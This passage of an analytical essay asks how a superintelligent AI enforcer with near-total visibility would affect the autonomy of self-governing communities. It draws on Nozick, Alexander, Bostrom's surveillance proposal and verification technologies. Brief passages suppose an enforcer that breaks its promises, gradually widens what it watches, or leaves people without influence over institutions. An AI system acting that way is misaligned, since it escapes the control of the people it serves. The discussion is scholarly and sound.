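The evidence on traffic policing is less consistent, with studies of different American police departments reaching conflicting conclusions about racial bias in stops and searches. In Lafayette, Louisiana, both cameras and officers issued speeding tickets, which allows an unusual comparison. Women received a larger share of the tickets from officers than of those from cameras. The same was generally true of Black drivers, although that result was less robust. Bias may not explain all of the difference, because officers and cameras may have monitored different roads at different times.

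Hartzog and colleagues acknowledge the problem, citing the legal scholar Elizabeth Joh, who argued that repeated stops alienate entire communities and that police often use a traffic offence as a pretext to look for other crimes. Automated enforcement would remove much of the opportunity for such stops. This is the best-supported objection to leaving gaps in enforcement, and it applies directly to minority communities. A neighbourhood may have little practical freedom under a rule that officers enforce there but ignore elsewhere.

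### Whether strict enforcement leads to repeal

Supporters of full enforcement also argue that it would expose bad laws and force legislators to change them. President Ulysses Grant said in his 1869 inaugural address that nothing was so effective in getting bad laws repealed as enforcing them strictly. A reader of Schneier's 2013 post applied this argument to American speed limits, which he considered absurdly low in many places. Drivers put up with them because they can usually ignore them. The reader expected a much stronger campaign for higher limits if every violation brought a ticket.

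Drivers who protest automated enforcement have often objected to the cameras rather than the traffic laws. Campaigners in Arlington, Texas, collected more than 11,000 signatures for a vote on red-light cameras in 2015, and 59 per cent of voters supported banning them. A writer for the American Civil Liberties Union recalled that support for a police drone programme in Houston collapsed after a senior official acknowledged that the drones could enforce traffic laws. In both cities, people left the traffic laws in place but rejected a means of detecting violations, which restored the gap between the law and its enforcement.

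*Imagining Perfect Surveillance*, an essay in the UCLA Law Review, explores why repeal might fail even if people could not remove the detector. It is written as a 2031 speech by a fictional programmer who helped build the Watcher, a machine that reports almost every crime. He had expected the machine to lead to the repeal of most drug laws, because it would catch the children of prosecutors and legislators as well as the poor. Instead, offenders whose names appeared online were too disgraced to campaign for repeal, and wealthy ones sought mercy for themselves. Long lists of crimes alarmed the public. Then people began to offend less, so the police could punish a larger share of those who continued, and the pressure for repeal faded. The story identifies a weakness in Grant's argument, although it is not evidence. Strict enforcement creates pressure to change a law only while many people are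 still breaking it and willing to defend themselves in public.

The history of American sodomy laws gives some support to both sides. In 1982 police in Atlanta arrested Michael Hardwick in his own bedroom, and he challenged Georgia's law, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1986. In 1998 police in Houston arrested John Lawrence and Tyron Garner in Lawrence's apartment, and in 2003 the Court used their case to strike down all remaining sodomy laws. Both challenges arose because police enforced a law they rarely applied in private homes. The second succeeded only after public opinion had changed, and opinion had changed partly because many gay couples had been living openly without being arrested.

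### Rewriting the rule

A legislature can also keep the detector and change the rule to suit it. Baseball is an unusually detailed example. A pitch that the batter does not swing at counts as a strike if it passes through the strike zone, the space above home plate that the rulebook defines by the batter's shoulders, trousers and knees. Human umpires have always judged this by eye. *Inside Baseball* (Wang, Kamino and colleagues, 2026) examines how Major League Baseball spent seven years automating the decision. It draws on interviews with seven league officials and eleven fans, and on visits to games where the league was testing the system.

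Twelve cameras could track the ball, but the league struggled to decide which strike zone to enforce. In practice the zone had always combined the rulebook's definition with the umpires' habits, and players had learned to play with that. The league chose a zone that differs from the rulebook's. It is a flat rectangle above the middle of the plate, with its top and bottom at fixed percentages of the batter's height. Fans still praised the system for making "correct" calls.

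The league also decided not to use the system for every pitch. In a 2024 survey, 54 per cent of players and coaches preferred to have umpires make the calls and let teams challenge some of them, which leaves some human error in place. Another 38 per cent wanted human umpires alone, and only 8 per cent wanted full automation. Fans were more open to full automation, at 23 per cent, but most also preferred an alternative. Since the 2026 season, major league teams have been able to challenge calls until they have been wrong twice in a game.

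This is good evidence that an organisation can revise a rule before enforcing it more fully. Together with the 14-kilometre tolerance on the speed cameras, it weakens the assumption that better detection must mean applying the old wording to every instant. But rewriting can also make law harder to follow. Penney and Schneier (2023) warn in *AI Microdirectives Could Soon Be Used for Law Enforcement* that AI systems could replace general rules with so many instructions for particular people and situations that nobody could understand the law well enough to challenge it.

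Baseball players and Arlington's drivers also had more influence than most minorities. The league wanted the players' cooperation and could test each version in lower divisions for years, and the drivers could win a citywide vote. A community of a few hundred people whose customs break a neutral rule may be the only group that finds full enforcement unbearable, and it would have to persuade a majority that barely notices the change.

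## What a superintelligent enforcer with neutral rules would change

A small community that cannot persuade a majority to change a rule would be safer if there were fewer common rules. Several writers have proposed letting many communities govern themselves while a central authority enforces only a ban on aggression, a right to leave and some protection for children. A superintelligent enforcer would act as this authority and observe almost everything. The historical cases support some of the predictions about how it would affect communities, but others are conjecture.

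### A framework for many utopias

The American philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known version in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He began with a thought experiment in which anyone can create a world by imagining it, and any inhabitant can leave to imagine another. A world lasts only if nobody in it would prefer another world that would also last. Nobody could exploit anyone for long, because people who received less than they contributed would leave for a world that gave them more.

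Since real people cannot create worlds, Nozick substituted communities that people join and leave voluntarily. A minimal state would keep the peace among them, doing no more than preventing force, theft and fraud and enforcing contracts. Communities under this libertarian state would not have to be libertarian themselves. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* gives as examples a community with private property, a commune or kibbutz, and a community that puts one form of worship at the centre of public life. Nozick accepted that perhaps no community would choose capitalism.

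Nozick also saw how the real world would differ from his model. Communities can harm their neighbours, people need time and effort to learn about the alternatives, and some leaders may keep members ignorant so that they stay. Children were an especially hard case. He thought they must somehow learn about other ways of life, but recognised that a strict community might not want its young people to hear about a sexually free one a hundred miles away. *Nozick's Utopia and the Problem of Children* points out that he left this problem unresolved, and adds that parents in an isolated community could neglect their children's education so badly that the children could not manage anywhere else.

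According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, Nozick still held in his later work that a society should compel people to follow only an "ethics of respect", which consists of negative rights, or rights against interference. This principle limits what an enforcer may demand, but it doesn't settle how much a child must know before her decision to stay in her community counts as free.

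### The Archipelago

The psychiatrist and essayist Scott Alexander developed a similar idea in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). In his story, a wizard reveals an uninhabited archipelago and gives a ship to any group large enough to found a colony. Conservative Christians, social justice activists and believers in unregulated capitalism settle on separate islands, each under its own charter. A joint government called UniGov then takes on several tasks. Alexander says little about what UniGov would need to find out to perform them, but much of this follows from the tasks.

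| UniGov's task | What it would have to know |
|---|---|
| Stop communities from attacking each other | Where armed groups are and what they are preparing |
| Stop harm that crosses borders, such as carbon emissions | What each community emits and whom it affects |
| Keep out media that a community has rejected | What information crosses each border, and what each community has agreed to receive |
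| Guarantee that anyone can leave | Whether relatives or leaders have threatened or obstructed somebody who wants to go |
| Enforce laws on child-rearing and teach every child about the other communities | What happens in homes and classrooms |
| Tax people who use a community's costly services and then move away to avoid paying for them | Where people have lived, what they received there and why they left |

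An enforcer could perform the first two tasks while knowing almost nothing about daily life on the islands, because it can detect a fleet or a power station from a distance. Protecting the right to leave would require it to know much more, because a father can threaten, in one sentence at the kitchen table, to disown his daughter if she leaves.

Alexander imagines a daughter of conservative Christians who turns out to be an atheist and a lesbian. She can walk into a UniGov embassy and receive a free flight to another island, and UniGov will destroy any community that uses even slight coercion to stop her. He recognises that some children will be too young to ask for help, or feel too frightened or guilty. UniGov therefore sends a teacher to every community to give a compulsory class about the other islands and where to find UniGov's representative. UniGov still depends largely on people coming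 forward, and neither Alexander nor Nozick proposed watching everybody all the time.

### Bostrom's case for watching everybody

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made that case in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. In one of his examples, people learn to make a nuclear weapon from glass, metal and batteries. Bostrom considers it plausible that more than one person in a million, or more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion, would cause mass destruction whatever the punishment. Since the threat of prison would not deter them, the police would have to stop them while they were still preparing.

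Bostrom describes a system that might do this. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted recordings to a central service. AI software classifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, an officer reviews the recording and can question the wearer, send a drone or order an arrest. He calculates that the system could monitor the whole world for about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of global GDP, and thinks it would probably pay for itself through ordinary law enforcement.

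Self-governing communities could not opt out of such a system, because if a single attacker could kill billions of people, every unmonitored building would endanger everyone else. Bostrom compares a state that refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps because it valued their privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. A monastery that refused the tags would be in the same position. Tags that could detect a weapon in the monastery would also record confessions there.

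But Bostrom specifies that the argument favours only the ability to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns. He also concedes several dangers. Surveillance could help despots survive rebellions and let an intolerant majority impose its views on every part of life. People with unpopular beliefs could no longer take refuge in anonymity, and others might become cautious and conventional. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, political progress might end. Even an inactive system would risk what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism".

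Bostrom does not say whether the benefits outweigh these dangers. The strength of his conditional argument depends on how likely a black ball is, which nobody knows. Still, that risk might persuade people who value local autonomy to agree to be watched, while a wish to enforce a right to leave probably would not.

### Closing the gaps

The most direct effect of near-total visibility would be to close enforcement gaps. Even a simple ban on aggression could cover a father who slaps his son, an initiation rite that leaves a scar and an elder who grabs a departing member by the arm. Police now hear about few such acts. An enforcer that detected all of them would reduce the cost of detection in the first section's inequality almost to zero. If it also controlled drones or could freeze bank accounts, the cost of enforcement would fall too.

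History supports the direction of this change. Officials began to disturb people they had previously left alone when Decius required certificates of sacrifice, and again when French tax inspectors obtained aerial photographs. It is conjecture that the gap would close almost completely, because every enforcer so far has depended on people who made mistakes or took bribes. Bostrom describes surveillance that still involves human officers before an arrest is made. In *The Panopticon Singularity*, the novelist Charles Stross describes a more extreme police state that combines omniscient surveillance with mechanical law enforcement.

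Some of what gaps in enforcement protect is valuable, including the private experiments that Penney and Schneier defended. Enforcing a few common rules would threaten much less of it than enforcing a modern legal code with thousands of offences. A community on one of Alexander's islands could still choose whether to ban marijuana.

### Leaders whom nobody needs

Community leaders have often obtained concessions because a ruler needed their cooperation, as the Orthodox patriarchate did with its strike in 1890 and the emirs of Northern Nigeria did over missionaries. A superintelligent enforcer would presumably speak every language, recognise every resident and need no bishop or emir to explain local custom, so a strike by the clergy would inconvenience their congregations but not the enforcer.

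Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues make a much broader version of this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, cultures and states have served human interests partly because they needed human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI systems replace people in these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want, and humans could gradually lose influence over them without any AI system seizing power. The paper is about humanity as a whole and a slow process driven by competition, while the enforcer here is one system with a fixed task. But a patriarch would lose influence for the same reason, since he could not bargain with a state that no longer needed him.

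The Ottoman evidence supports part of this prediction, since officials tried to take over the clergy's certificate work once they had other sources of information. But an enforcer that could manage entirely without local help would be new, because every past ruler needed some. Even the Xinjiang authorities needed cadres to visit households.

It is also unclear how much ordinary members would lose, because Ottoman communities kept their worship and marriage law while their clergy lost power. An enforcer that strictly followed neutral rules would not trade concessions for help, so a community's autonomy would depend on how the rules were written and interpreted.

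### One meaning for coercion

Most versions of the arrangement forbid coercion, but people disagree about what coercion is. Nozick examined the difference between a threat and an offer in his 1969 essay *Coercion*. Roughly, a threat would make a person worse off than they would otherwise have been, and an offer would make them better off. But "otherwise" can mean what normally happens or what morality requires, so the same proposal can be a threat under one meaning and an offer under the other.

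Amish shunning is a good test. Members refuse to eat or do business with someone who has broken the church's rules. Suppose a man tells his sister that he will stop eating with her if she leaves the church. He is threatening her if the comparison is with their normal family life, but if he owes nobody his company, he is only withdrawing something he was free to give or refuse.

Congregations also enforce each other's decisions, as Alexander describes in his *Book Review* (2017) of *Legal Systems Very Different from Ours*. A member in good standing who dislikes the rules can easily move to another congregation. But if a congregation accepts someone whom another is shunning, all of its members will be shunned too. An enforcer could regard this as a well-designed system of voluntary exit or as a boycott that punishes people for taking in someone who is being shunned.

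Human courts in different places can disagree for generations about what a word such as "coercion" means, and most families never go to court, so they decide for themselves. A single enforcer that saw every case would need a consistent answer. The programmers who automated speed limits and the baseball league that automated the strike zone had to settle questions that human officials had left open. Those rules concerned numbers, so extending the pattern to moral terms is an extrapolation, but "coercion" probably leaves more to settle. The enforcer could define the word differently in different communities, but it would then need a common standard for how far the definitions could differ.

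Defining "harm" causes similar trouble. Alexander distinguishes a strict principle, which counts only things like violence or theft, from a loose one, which also counts indirect damage to society. Under the loose principle, he warns, almost any way of life can look harmful to somebody, and people go back to fighting to control each other. An enforcer that applied the loose principle and could see nearly everything would find violations everywhere.

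### Caution and the demand for more rules

Communities might also change their customs before anyone ordered them to. French peasants built darker houses because of the tax on windows. An abbot who was unsure whether a harsh penance counted as coercion might drop it, and the monks might never learn whether it had been allowed. Bostrom expects individuals to become more guarded for similar reasons. But the effect may fade as people get used to monitoring, as Chen and Zhan found in China. A superintelligent enforcer could also reduce the uncertainty by answering questions in advance for millions of people at once. Communities would then know what was allowed, though they might fall into the habit of asking permission.

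Another risk is that people would demand more rules once they could see more wrongs. In Alexander's story, for example, UniGov begins by forbidding war, and within a few paragraphs it is regulating emissions, broadcasts, schools and taxes. Each addition answers a real problem, and most readers would probably accept several of them. An enforcer that revealed how many children in closed communities received no medical treatment would create strong pressure to add another rule, because outsiders could no longer say that they did not know about a harm they could now measure and stop.

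The historical evidence on this is mixed. States often found new uses for information they had gathered for taxation. But British officials in Northern Nigeria knowingly tolerated slavery because they depended on slave-owning aristocrats. An enforcer that did not depend on aristocrats would not have that reason to tolerate such practices.

A demand for new rules matters only if somebody can add them. *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?* discusses an objection by the political theorist Chandran Kukathas, who thinks the minimal state would ruin Nozick's framework because a state has a life and interests of its own. This is a serious objection to a human government, because states have often expanded their tasks. Whether it applies to an AI system would depend on how people had built the system and who could change its instructions, and the record of past states cannot settle that.

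### A right to leave in three communities

To see the difference that visibility makes, suppose every community must obey this rule: any adult may leave at any time, nobody may use force or coercion to stop them, and every child must learn that other communities exist. The rule applies to a monastery, a commune with shared property and a closed religious community that runs its own school. These three communities are invented, but courts have dealt with similar disputes.

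At first the enforcer acts only on complaints, much as Trajan told Pliny to punish Christians only when someone accused them. In a Catholic monastery, the monks have promised to stay for life and have given away their property. Under canon law, a monk who leaves cannot demand payment for past work, although the order must treat him with fairness and charity, so he might leave with a coat and a train fare. The enforcer receives a complaint only if the abbot locks the gate or refuses to return his passport, which in most years does not happen.

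The commune has 100 members and owns $10 million in common, of which $9.5 million is land and buildings. Under its articles, people who leave take nothing. A woman who has worked there for twenty years leaves and complains that she cannot afford a room. The enforcer must decide whether the prospect of poverty coerces members into staying. The Supreme Court of Canada considered a related question in *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970). A colony of Hutterites, a Christian group that holds property in common, had expelled members who had joined another church, and the expelled members asked for a share of the colony's assets. The majority refused because the members had accepted the colony's terms, but one judge dissented on grounds of religious freedom.

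In the closed religious community, pupils leave school at fourteen and learn that outsiders are damned. Adults know how to leave, and a few do. A child who has never heard of the enforcer cannot complain to it, so the people with the fewest choices are also the least likely to report anything. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Justice William Douglas objected that the Court should have considered what the children wanted.

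Suppose the enforcer can observe almost everything and acts on whatever it finds. In the monastery, it learns that one monk told the abbot in January that he wanted to leave. The abbot asked him to wait until Easter and warned him that he was endangering his soul, and the monk stayed. Offering a ticket to every monk who wavered would defeat the purpose of the vow, which is to carry people through periods of doubt. Waiting to be asked would respect the vow but might abandon a monk who was too frightened to ask. A system that understood people well enough could perhaps tell whether this monk was going through a period of doubt or was too frightened to ask for help.

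The enforcer discovers that thirty members of the commune would leave if they could take an equal share of the property, worth $100,000 each. The commune has enough cash to pay five of them, but would have to sell land to pay a sixth. When the enforcer relied on complaints, the commune could give an occasional leaver a few thousand dollars and keep the matter private. Now that the enforcer knows of thirty cases, it needs a general rule. If it decides that leavers must receive a share, the same rule seems to apply to the monastery, where nobody has complained. If it decides otherwise, many of the thirty will stay because they can't afford to leave.

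The closed religious community would change most. The enforcer would see a teacher beating pupils and could stop him at once under almost any interpretation of the rules. It would also see that nobody had told the children about other communities, although the rules require it. It could send someone to teach Alexander's compulsory class, but parents might tell their children every evening that the teacher was lying, and the enforcer would hear that too. It would have to decide whether parents may contradict the class, and either decision would strongly influence whether the community's beliefs survived another generation.

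The wording of the rule stayed the same in all three places. When the enforcer knew only about cases that drew complaints, it could leave most of the hard questions to the people involved. Once it saw every case, even a decision to do nothing became a ruling that other communities could rely on.

### Whether understanding requires standardising

An AI system that understands a practice in context may not have to force it into one of a few categories. The officials Scott describes did so because they could not process anything more complicated, and much of the argument so far assumes that a powerful enforcer would do the same.

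*Meaning Is Not A Metric* (Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models could overcome this limitation. It uses a distinction that the anthropologist Clifford Geertz made famous, between thin description, which records what somebody did, and thick description, which explains what it meant to the people involved. Its example is the Kula ring, in which Trobriand Islanders crossed dangerous waters to exchange necklaces and armbands that nobody wore. A record of the transactions alone would make the voyages look pointless, because it would leave out that the objects were signs of achievement and standing.

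Large organisations have relied on thin descriptions, such as test scores and hospital readmission rates, because only human experts could write and interpret thick ones. Kommers and colleagues argue that language models can now do part of this work on a large scale. They also want such systems to preserve several interpretations of the same act, including those of insiders and outside scholars. In the monastery, the enforcer might then be able to distinguish a fast that a monk has chosen from a punishment that his abbot has imposed, even though the two would look the same on camera.

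Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan are much more sceptical. In the Belfer Center's *Seeing Like a Data Structure*, they argue that software repeats the simplifications Scott described, faster and in more places. A data structure organises information so that a program can act on it. A local café becomes a menu, a list of reservation times and a hundred ratings, and its role as a place where neighbours meet disappears. They say AI systems also sort a messy world into categories and patterns, and that people who delegate this work may no longer understand the result. They think the problem comes from relying on rigid systems at all, so better algorithms and more data will not solve it.

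Kommers and colleagues acknowledge that a system that claimed to respect context might apply one culture's standards everywhere and make those standards harder to notice. They also warn that a state could use the same methods to find people guilty of what George Orwell called thoughtcrime. Their paper is a proposal and does not show that language models can yet produce reliable thick descriptions across cultures.

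Neither side's evidence comes from a superintelligent system. Schneier and Raghavan's examples are mostly recommendation services and delivery apps, whose designers had little reason to represent a café's social life. A far more capable system might describe a custom better than any anthropologist, so their argument does not prove that understanding a custom must standardise it.

To act on that understanding, an enforcer would have to turn a long account of a monk's life into a decision to intervene or not. Kommers and colleagues suggest a similar step, in which a model writes a detailed definition for each situation and then scores how strongly something is present, for example from 0 to 3. Two communities with different histories would receive the same treatment whenever they fell on the same side of the line for intervention. Human judges draw such lines too, and a good judge who knows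 the history may draw them more wisely. Better understanding would probably reduce crude mistakes, but the enforcer would still need a common standard.

### Exceptions and indifference

Better information can also make a ruler more accommodating. Colonial officials in south-eastern Nigeria did less damage after they learned how Igbo villages governed themselves. An enforcer that could see why the commune kept no cash might let it pay departing members over ten years. It could give the monastery different terms, because a monk who gives up his property knows that he is doing so for life. Human legislators seldom write such narrow exceptions, because officials could not check who qualified.

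*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) summarises the economist Elinor Ostrom's research on communities that have managed pastures, forests and fisheries for centuries. Their rules tended to fit local conditions, and a superintelligent enforcer might be able to write rules that do the same. But the people who monitored compliance were also usually members of the community or accountable to it, and a distant system could write excellent exceptions for local conditions without being either.

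People also object to exceptions they do not receive. Ottoman officials used the principle of equality against the Armenian parish boards, whose powers had a basis in state law. A member of the commune who had to wait ten years for her money could reasonably ask why someone in the next valley was paid at once. The more closely the enforcer fitted its rules to each community, the less neutral they would look.

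The strongest reassurance may be that the enforcer would have no interest in making communities conform. Most rulers in the earlier cases interfered because they wanted revenue, soldiers, religious unity or political loyalty. For an enforcer that wanted none of these, the value of conformity in the inequality would be zero, and effortless detection would make no difference. Communities would be safer than under any empire that spared them only because governing them was expensive. On this view, the history of Xinjiang is a poor guide, since the government there set out to change how Muslims lived.

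A neutral enforcer would have no reason to interfere with customs that no common rule touches, such as liturgy, diet, dress and most of family life. The monastery's vow and the closed community's school are less secure. The enforcer might not care whether a child grows up devout, but it would care whether she knew she could leave, because its purpose is to uphold that rule. It would therefore have a reason to intervene wherever a custom came near a rule, and the ease of intervening would again matter. Any estimate of how many customs this would affect is conjecture, because nobody has written the rules.

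### Members who want protection

Some community members would welcome the enforcer because it could protect them from their own leaders. Colonial governments upheld warrant chiefs whom villagers could not remove, but an enforcer that did not need chiefs would have little reason to do so. It could stop a leader from beating a follower or locking up a runaway, even where no inspector had visited. An enforcer that upheld a right to leave would have supported the enslaved people who walked away from Banamba.

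People who stay may benefit too. Alexander argues that when workers can easily move to another community, their employers have to treat them better to keep them. But he doubts this would work well in practice. Americans can move between fifty states with different taxes, schools and gun laws, yet few move for political reasons, because they don't want to leave their property, friends, family and jobs. The enforcer could unlock a gate and pay for a flight, but it could not replace the family the departing daughter leaves behind.

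A blog post titled *why i think archipelago is the worst post on slate star* raises the opposite worry. If leaving to start a new community were everyone's highest right, its author argues, people would leave whenever they faced a conflict or a punishment, and most communities would shrink to one or two members. Alexander's evidence suggests this is exaggerated, since most people stay put even when moving is easy. The worry is more plausible for communities that depend on leaving being hard, such as a commune that keeps its members' property or a church whose members shun anyone who leaves.

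Such a community might lose a third of its members within a few years of the enforcer's arrival. Its leaders would call this the destruction of their way of life, and for the members who had wanted to stay, they might well be right. Those who left would have gained the power to live by rules they preferred. Counting departures alone would not show how much autonomy people had lost or gained, because some members might have stayed out of conviction and others because everyone they loved was still there.

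## What could replace incapacity as a protection

An enforcer that could see everything might promise to act as if it could not, but the promise would last only while the enforcer wanted to keep it or something forced it to. Communities would have to trust the enforcer, whereas they don't have to trust a ruler who lacks the means to interfere. A Burmese king who could not supply an army in the hills left most villages there alone whatever he thought of them, and his successors had little choice but to do the same.

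Political scientists call this a commitment problem. A ruler may sincerely promise to leave a community alone, but the community can't safely rely on that promise if the ruler will later have both the power and a reason to break it. A successor may feel no duty to keep it, or an emergency may seem to justify an exception. Lugard's successors largely kept his promise not to interfere with Islam in Northern Nigeria, but breaking it would have risked a revolt. An enforcer that could put down any revolt would not have that reason to keep its word.

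A promise can also weaken without anyone clearly breaking it. *Privacy Nicks* (2024) argues that privacy law relies on social norms to decide which intrusions are serious, even though people get used to surveillance. By ignoring small intrusions, such as cameras on doorbells and glasses, the law helps make surveillance normal. An enforcer might begin by watching the roads between communities, then their gates and eventually their meeting halls, with no single step large enough to provoke resistance.

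Several arrangements could each reproduce some effects of incapacity. How well they protect a community depends partly on how hard it would be for the enforcer, or the people who control it, to undo them.

### A short list of rules

A common authority might be limited to enforcing a fixed list of rules, with no power to add to it. Kukathas, the political theorist who objected to Nozick's minimal state, defends an authority with similarly modest aims in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003). He describes a free society as an archipelago of competing and overlapping jurisdictions, with no hierarchy of authorities. Its fundamental principle is freedom of association, so people may live with others as their consciences direct.

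Policy's *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (2003), a review of the book, contrasts this with the view of many recent liberals, who would give minority groups special rights to protect their culture but expect them to respect their members' liberal rights. Kukathas would give groups no special rights but would let them run themselves illiberally, and members who objected could leave. Mises Review's *The Inviolable Conscience* (2005) says Kukathas sympathizes with some forms of anarchism but accepts some role for government.

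The authority Kukathas has in mind is indifferent to how communities live. His earlier article, *Liberalism and Multiculturalism*, begins with a line from Thomas Hobbes: "The greatest liberty of subjects, dependeth on the silence of the law." Under a weak ruler, many laws had little effect because nobody was there to enforce them. With only a short list of common laws, most of life would fall outside them, so an enforcer could watch a monastery's fasts all year and have no rule to apply.

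The main objection is that such an authority abandons a community's weaker members. An adult may choose to give all her property to a religious commune, but a child born there later made no such choice and may grow up with nothing to live on outside. If the authority tolerated everything short of aggression against outsiders, the archipelago might contain no community that valued liberty, and some communities might permit slavery. Levy's *Rationalism, Pluralism, and the History of Liberal Ideas* describes a recurring tension in liberal thought between fear of the centralising state and fear of local, customary and religious power. A short list protects people from the state partly by leaving some of them in the power of parents, elders and priests.

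The right to leave is supposed to answer this objection, but an enforcer can guarantee that right to children only by closely watching homes and classrooms. The number of rules may therefore matter less than what the enforcer has to find out to apply them.

Keeping the list closed is also hard. If a hundred communities share an enforcer and all must agree to any new rule, a single slaveholding community could block a ban on slavery. If seventy-five votes were enough, seventy-five communities could outlaw the customs of the other twenty-five. Under either voting rule, the enforcer could lengthen the list in practice by interpreting an old word more broadly.

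### Waiting for a complaint

An enforcer could also follow Trajan's rule and act only when a named person complains. This would have the same effect as a distant government not knowing about offences nobody reported. Families and congregations could settle most quarrels themselves, and a harmless breach of the rules would go unpunished unless it upset someone enough to complain.

The procedure fails people who cannot complain, such as a small child, a prisoner or a wife who expects to lose her children if she speaks. The enforcer could let relatives, doctors or former members complain for them. But letting more people complain also makes it easier for a hostile neighbour to bring in the enforcer. Penalties for false accusations would discourage some malicious complaints, but also some true ones that the complainant could not prove.

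If the enforcer had been recording all along, a complaint about one blow could open twenty years of a family's life to inspection. So the rule would also have to limit what the enforcer could examine after a complaint, and preferably stop it from recording homes at all.

It would also be hard to defend an enforcer that watched a man beat his son and did nothing because nobody had complained. A rule of acting only on complaints would therefore probably last longer if the enforcer could not see into homes.

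### Inspections that reveal a single fact

In a conference talk, Garfinkel (2018) argued that better methods of inspection can sometimes improve both security and privacy, although people often assume that more security requires less privacy. A police officer who wants to know whether a bag contains a bomb can open it and see everything the owner is carrying. With a trained dog, the officer opens the bag only if the dog barks. The owner can see that the police used a dog and hear whether it barked, so the officer would find it hard to lie about the result.

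Software can do something similar with records. Suppose somebody robs three banks, and the police want to know whose phone was near all three. They could collect the records of three phone masts and search through tens of thousands of people's calls. Garfinkel describes a method published in 2014 that reveals only the names that appear in all three sets of records. It uses secure multiparty computation, in which several parties calculate a result from their combined data without showing the data to each other.

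Even a narrow search can disturb many innocent people if it makes mistakes. If software checked a million peaceful homes for violence each day and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, officials would visit 1,000 innocent families a day.

In *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) call the general aim "structured transparency". A system has it to the extent that it enforces agreed standards about who can know what, when they can know it and what they can do with the knowledge. They divide it into five components, which the table applies to a hypothetical inspection of a closed religious school, where software looks for beatings.

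| Component | What it provides | At the school |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | People can process information without seeing it | Software analyses recordings that no official can watch |
| Output privacy | The recipient cannot use the result to infer other facts | A report of "no beatings" gives no clue to what the pupils learned |
| Input verification | The information comes from a trusted source | The recordings are from the school's own classrooms, and nobody has replaced them |
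| Output verification | The processing was what the parties agreed | The school can confirm that the software looked only for beatings |
| Flow governance | Everyone with a stake has a guarantee that the intended use will continue | Nobody can make the software look for something else without the school's consent |

Trask and colleagues also explain why this has been hard to achieve. Once someone has a copy of information, its owner has little control over how they use it. Facts also tend to come bundled together. A driver's licence, for example, can't prove a customer's age without showing her other details. An independent overseer can help prevent misuse, but then the overseer sees the information and needs overseeing too. Cryptography can separate the facts and let an auditor check data without reading it, though Trask and colleagues think nobody can ever fully solve the copying problem.

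Nuclear arms control provides some of the most demanding tests, because a state may want to prove that an object is a genuine warhead without revealing its design. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, demonstrated a way to do this with neutrons. The inspector needs one reference warhead that she trusts, perhaps taken from a missile of her choice, and checks whether another is identical to it. Neutrons that pass through a warhead produce bubbles in detectors behind it. The bubble counts would normally form a rough image of the inside, so the warhead's owner secretly prepares the detectors with the reverse of that image.

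Suppose the beam would produce 1,200 bubbles in each detector if nothing were in the way. The reference warhead lets through enough neutrons for 500 bubbles at one point and 800 at another, so the owner loads those detectors with 700 and 400 bubbles beforehand. After a test of a genuine warhead, every detector shows 1,200 bubbles, apart from random variation, so the inspector learns nothing about the design. A fake that let through enough neutrons for 900 bubbles at the first point would bring that detector's total to 1,600, and she would notice the difference.

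The owner could try to cheat by preparing one set of detectors to suit a fake, so the inspector randomly decides which set goes with which object, including the reference warhead. With ten objects and a test that misses one mismatch in ten, a cheating owner would have at most a 19 per cent chance of escaping detection in a single round (1/10 + 1/10 × 9/10), and repeating the test reduces that chance. A mismatch can also reveal something about the design, which gives the owner another reason to be honest. Philippe and colleagues tested the idea on small cubes of aluminium and steel, with one matching arrangement and four altered ones.

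Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, addressed a different weakness, that neither side can be sure what a modern computer chip is doing. They built a circuit with no software from about 500 parts, each large enough to test or X-ray individually. It shows the inspector two neutron counts, one for energies at which uranium-235 absorbs neutrons strongly and one for energies at which it does not. A sheet of uranium of undisclosed thickness in the beam disguises the true values. The ratio of the two counts was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for a plate of depleted uranium that stood in for a fake, a difference of six standard deviations.

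The experiment used flat plates rather than warheads and did not include plutonium. Kowitt and colleagues have not yet tested the circuit against fakes with a different shape, and they leave open how the two sides would certify the detector, cables and power supply. They add that no state has yet tried to verify another's dismantling of nuclear weapons under an arms control agreement.

Other work applies cryptography to records. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry, 2025) describes a digital "passport" for each warhead. Whenever a warhead moves or changes status, its owner publishes a code that locks in the new record without revealing it, and a mathematical proof that the change followed the treaty. The other side can occasionally demand to see selected records. Researchers showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023. The proof shows only that the records follow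 the rules, so the system depends on each state entering accurate information. Perry argues that states have good reasons to keep accurate inventories and that satellites could expose some false entries.

By 2026, researchers had shown that an inspector can compare simple objects, or check records against precise rules, while learning very little else, but they had not shown that a machine can check for coercion in the same way. An inspector can compare a warhead with a reference warhead, but there is no reference copy of a free decision to stay in a monastery. Software that judged such decisions would have to interpret almost everything the monks said to each other. Whoever controlled it could also switch it from detecting whether anyone had hit a child to detecting whether anyone had prayed. Trask and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty when they ask for whom a flow of information is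 ideal.

Somebody has to physically alter the neutron circuit before it can measure anything else. Kowitt and colleagues count this as a loss of flexibility, but it would be valuable to a community as a small-scale form of incapacity. An inspection device with the same limitation could not measure anything new until someone modified it, and the community could watch for anyone who came to do so. But the two sides can trust the circuit because it is simple enough to take apart, and a system that understood coercion would be far more complex.

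### Separating observation, judgement and action

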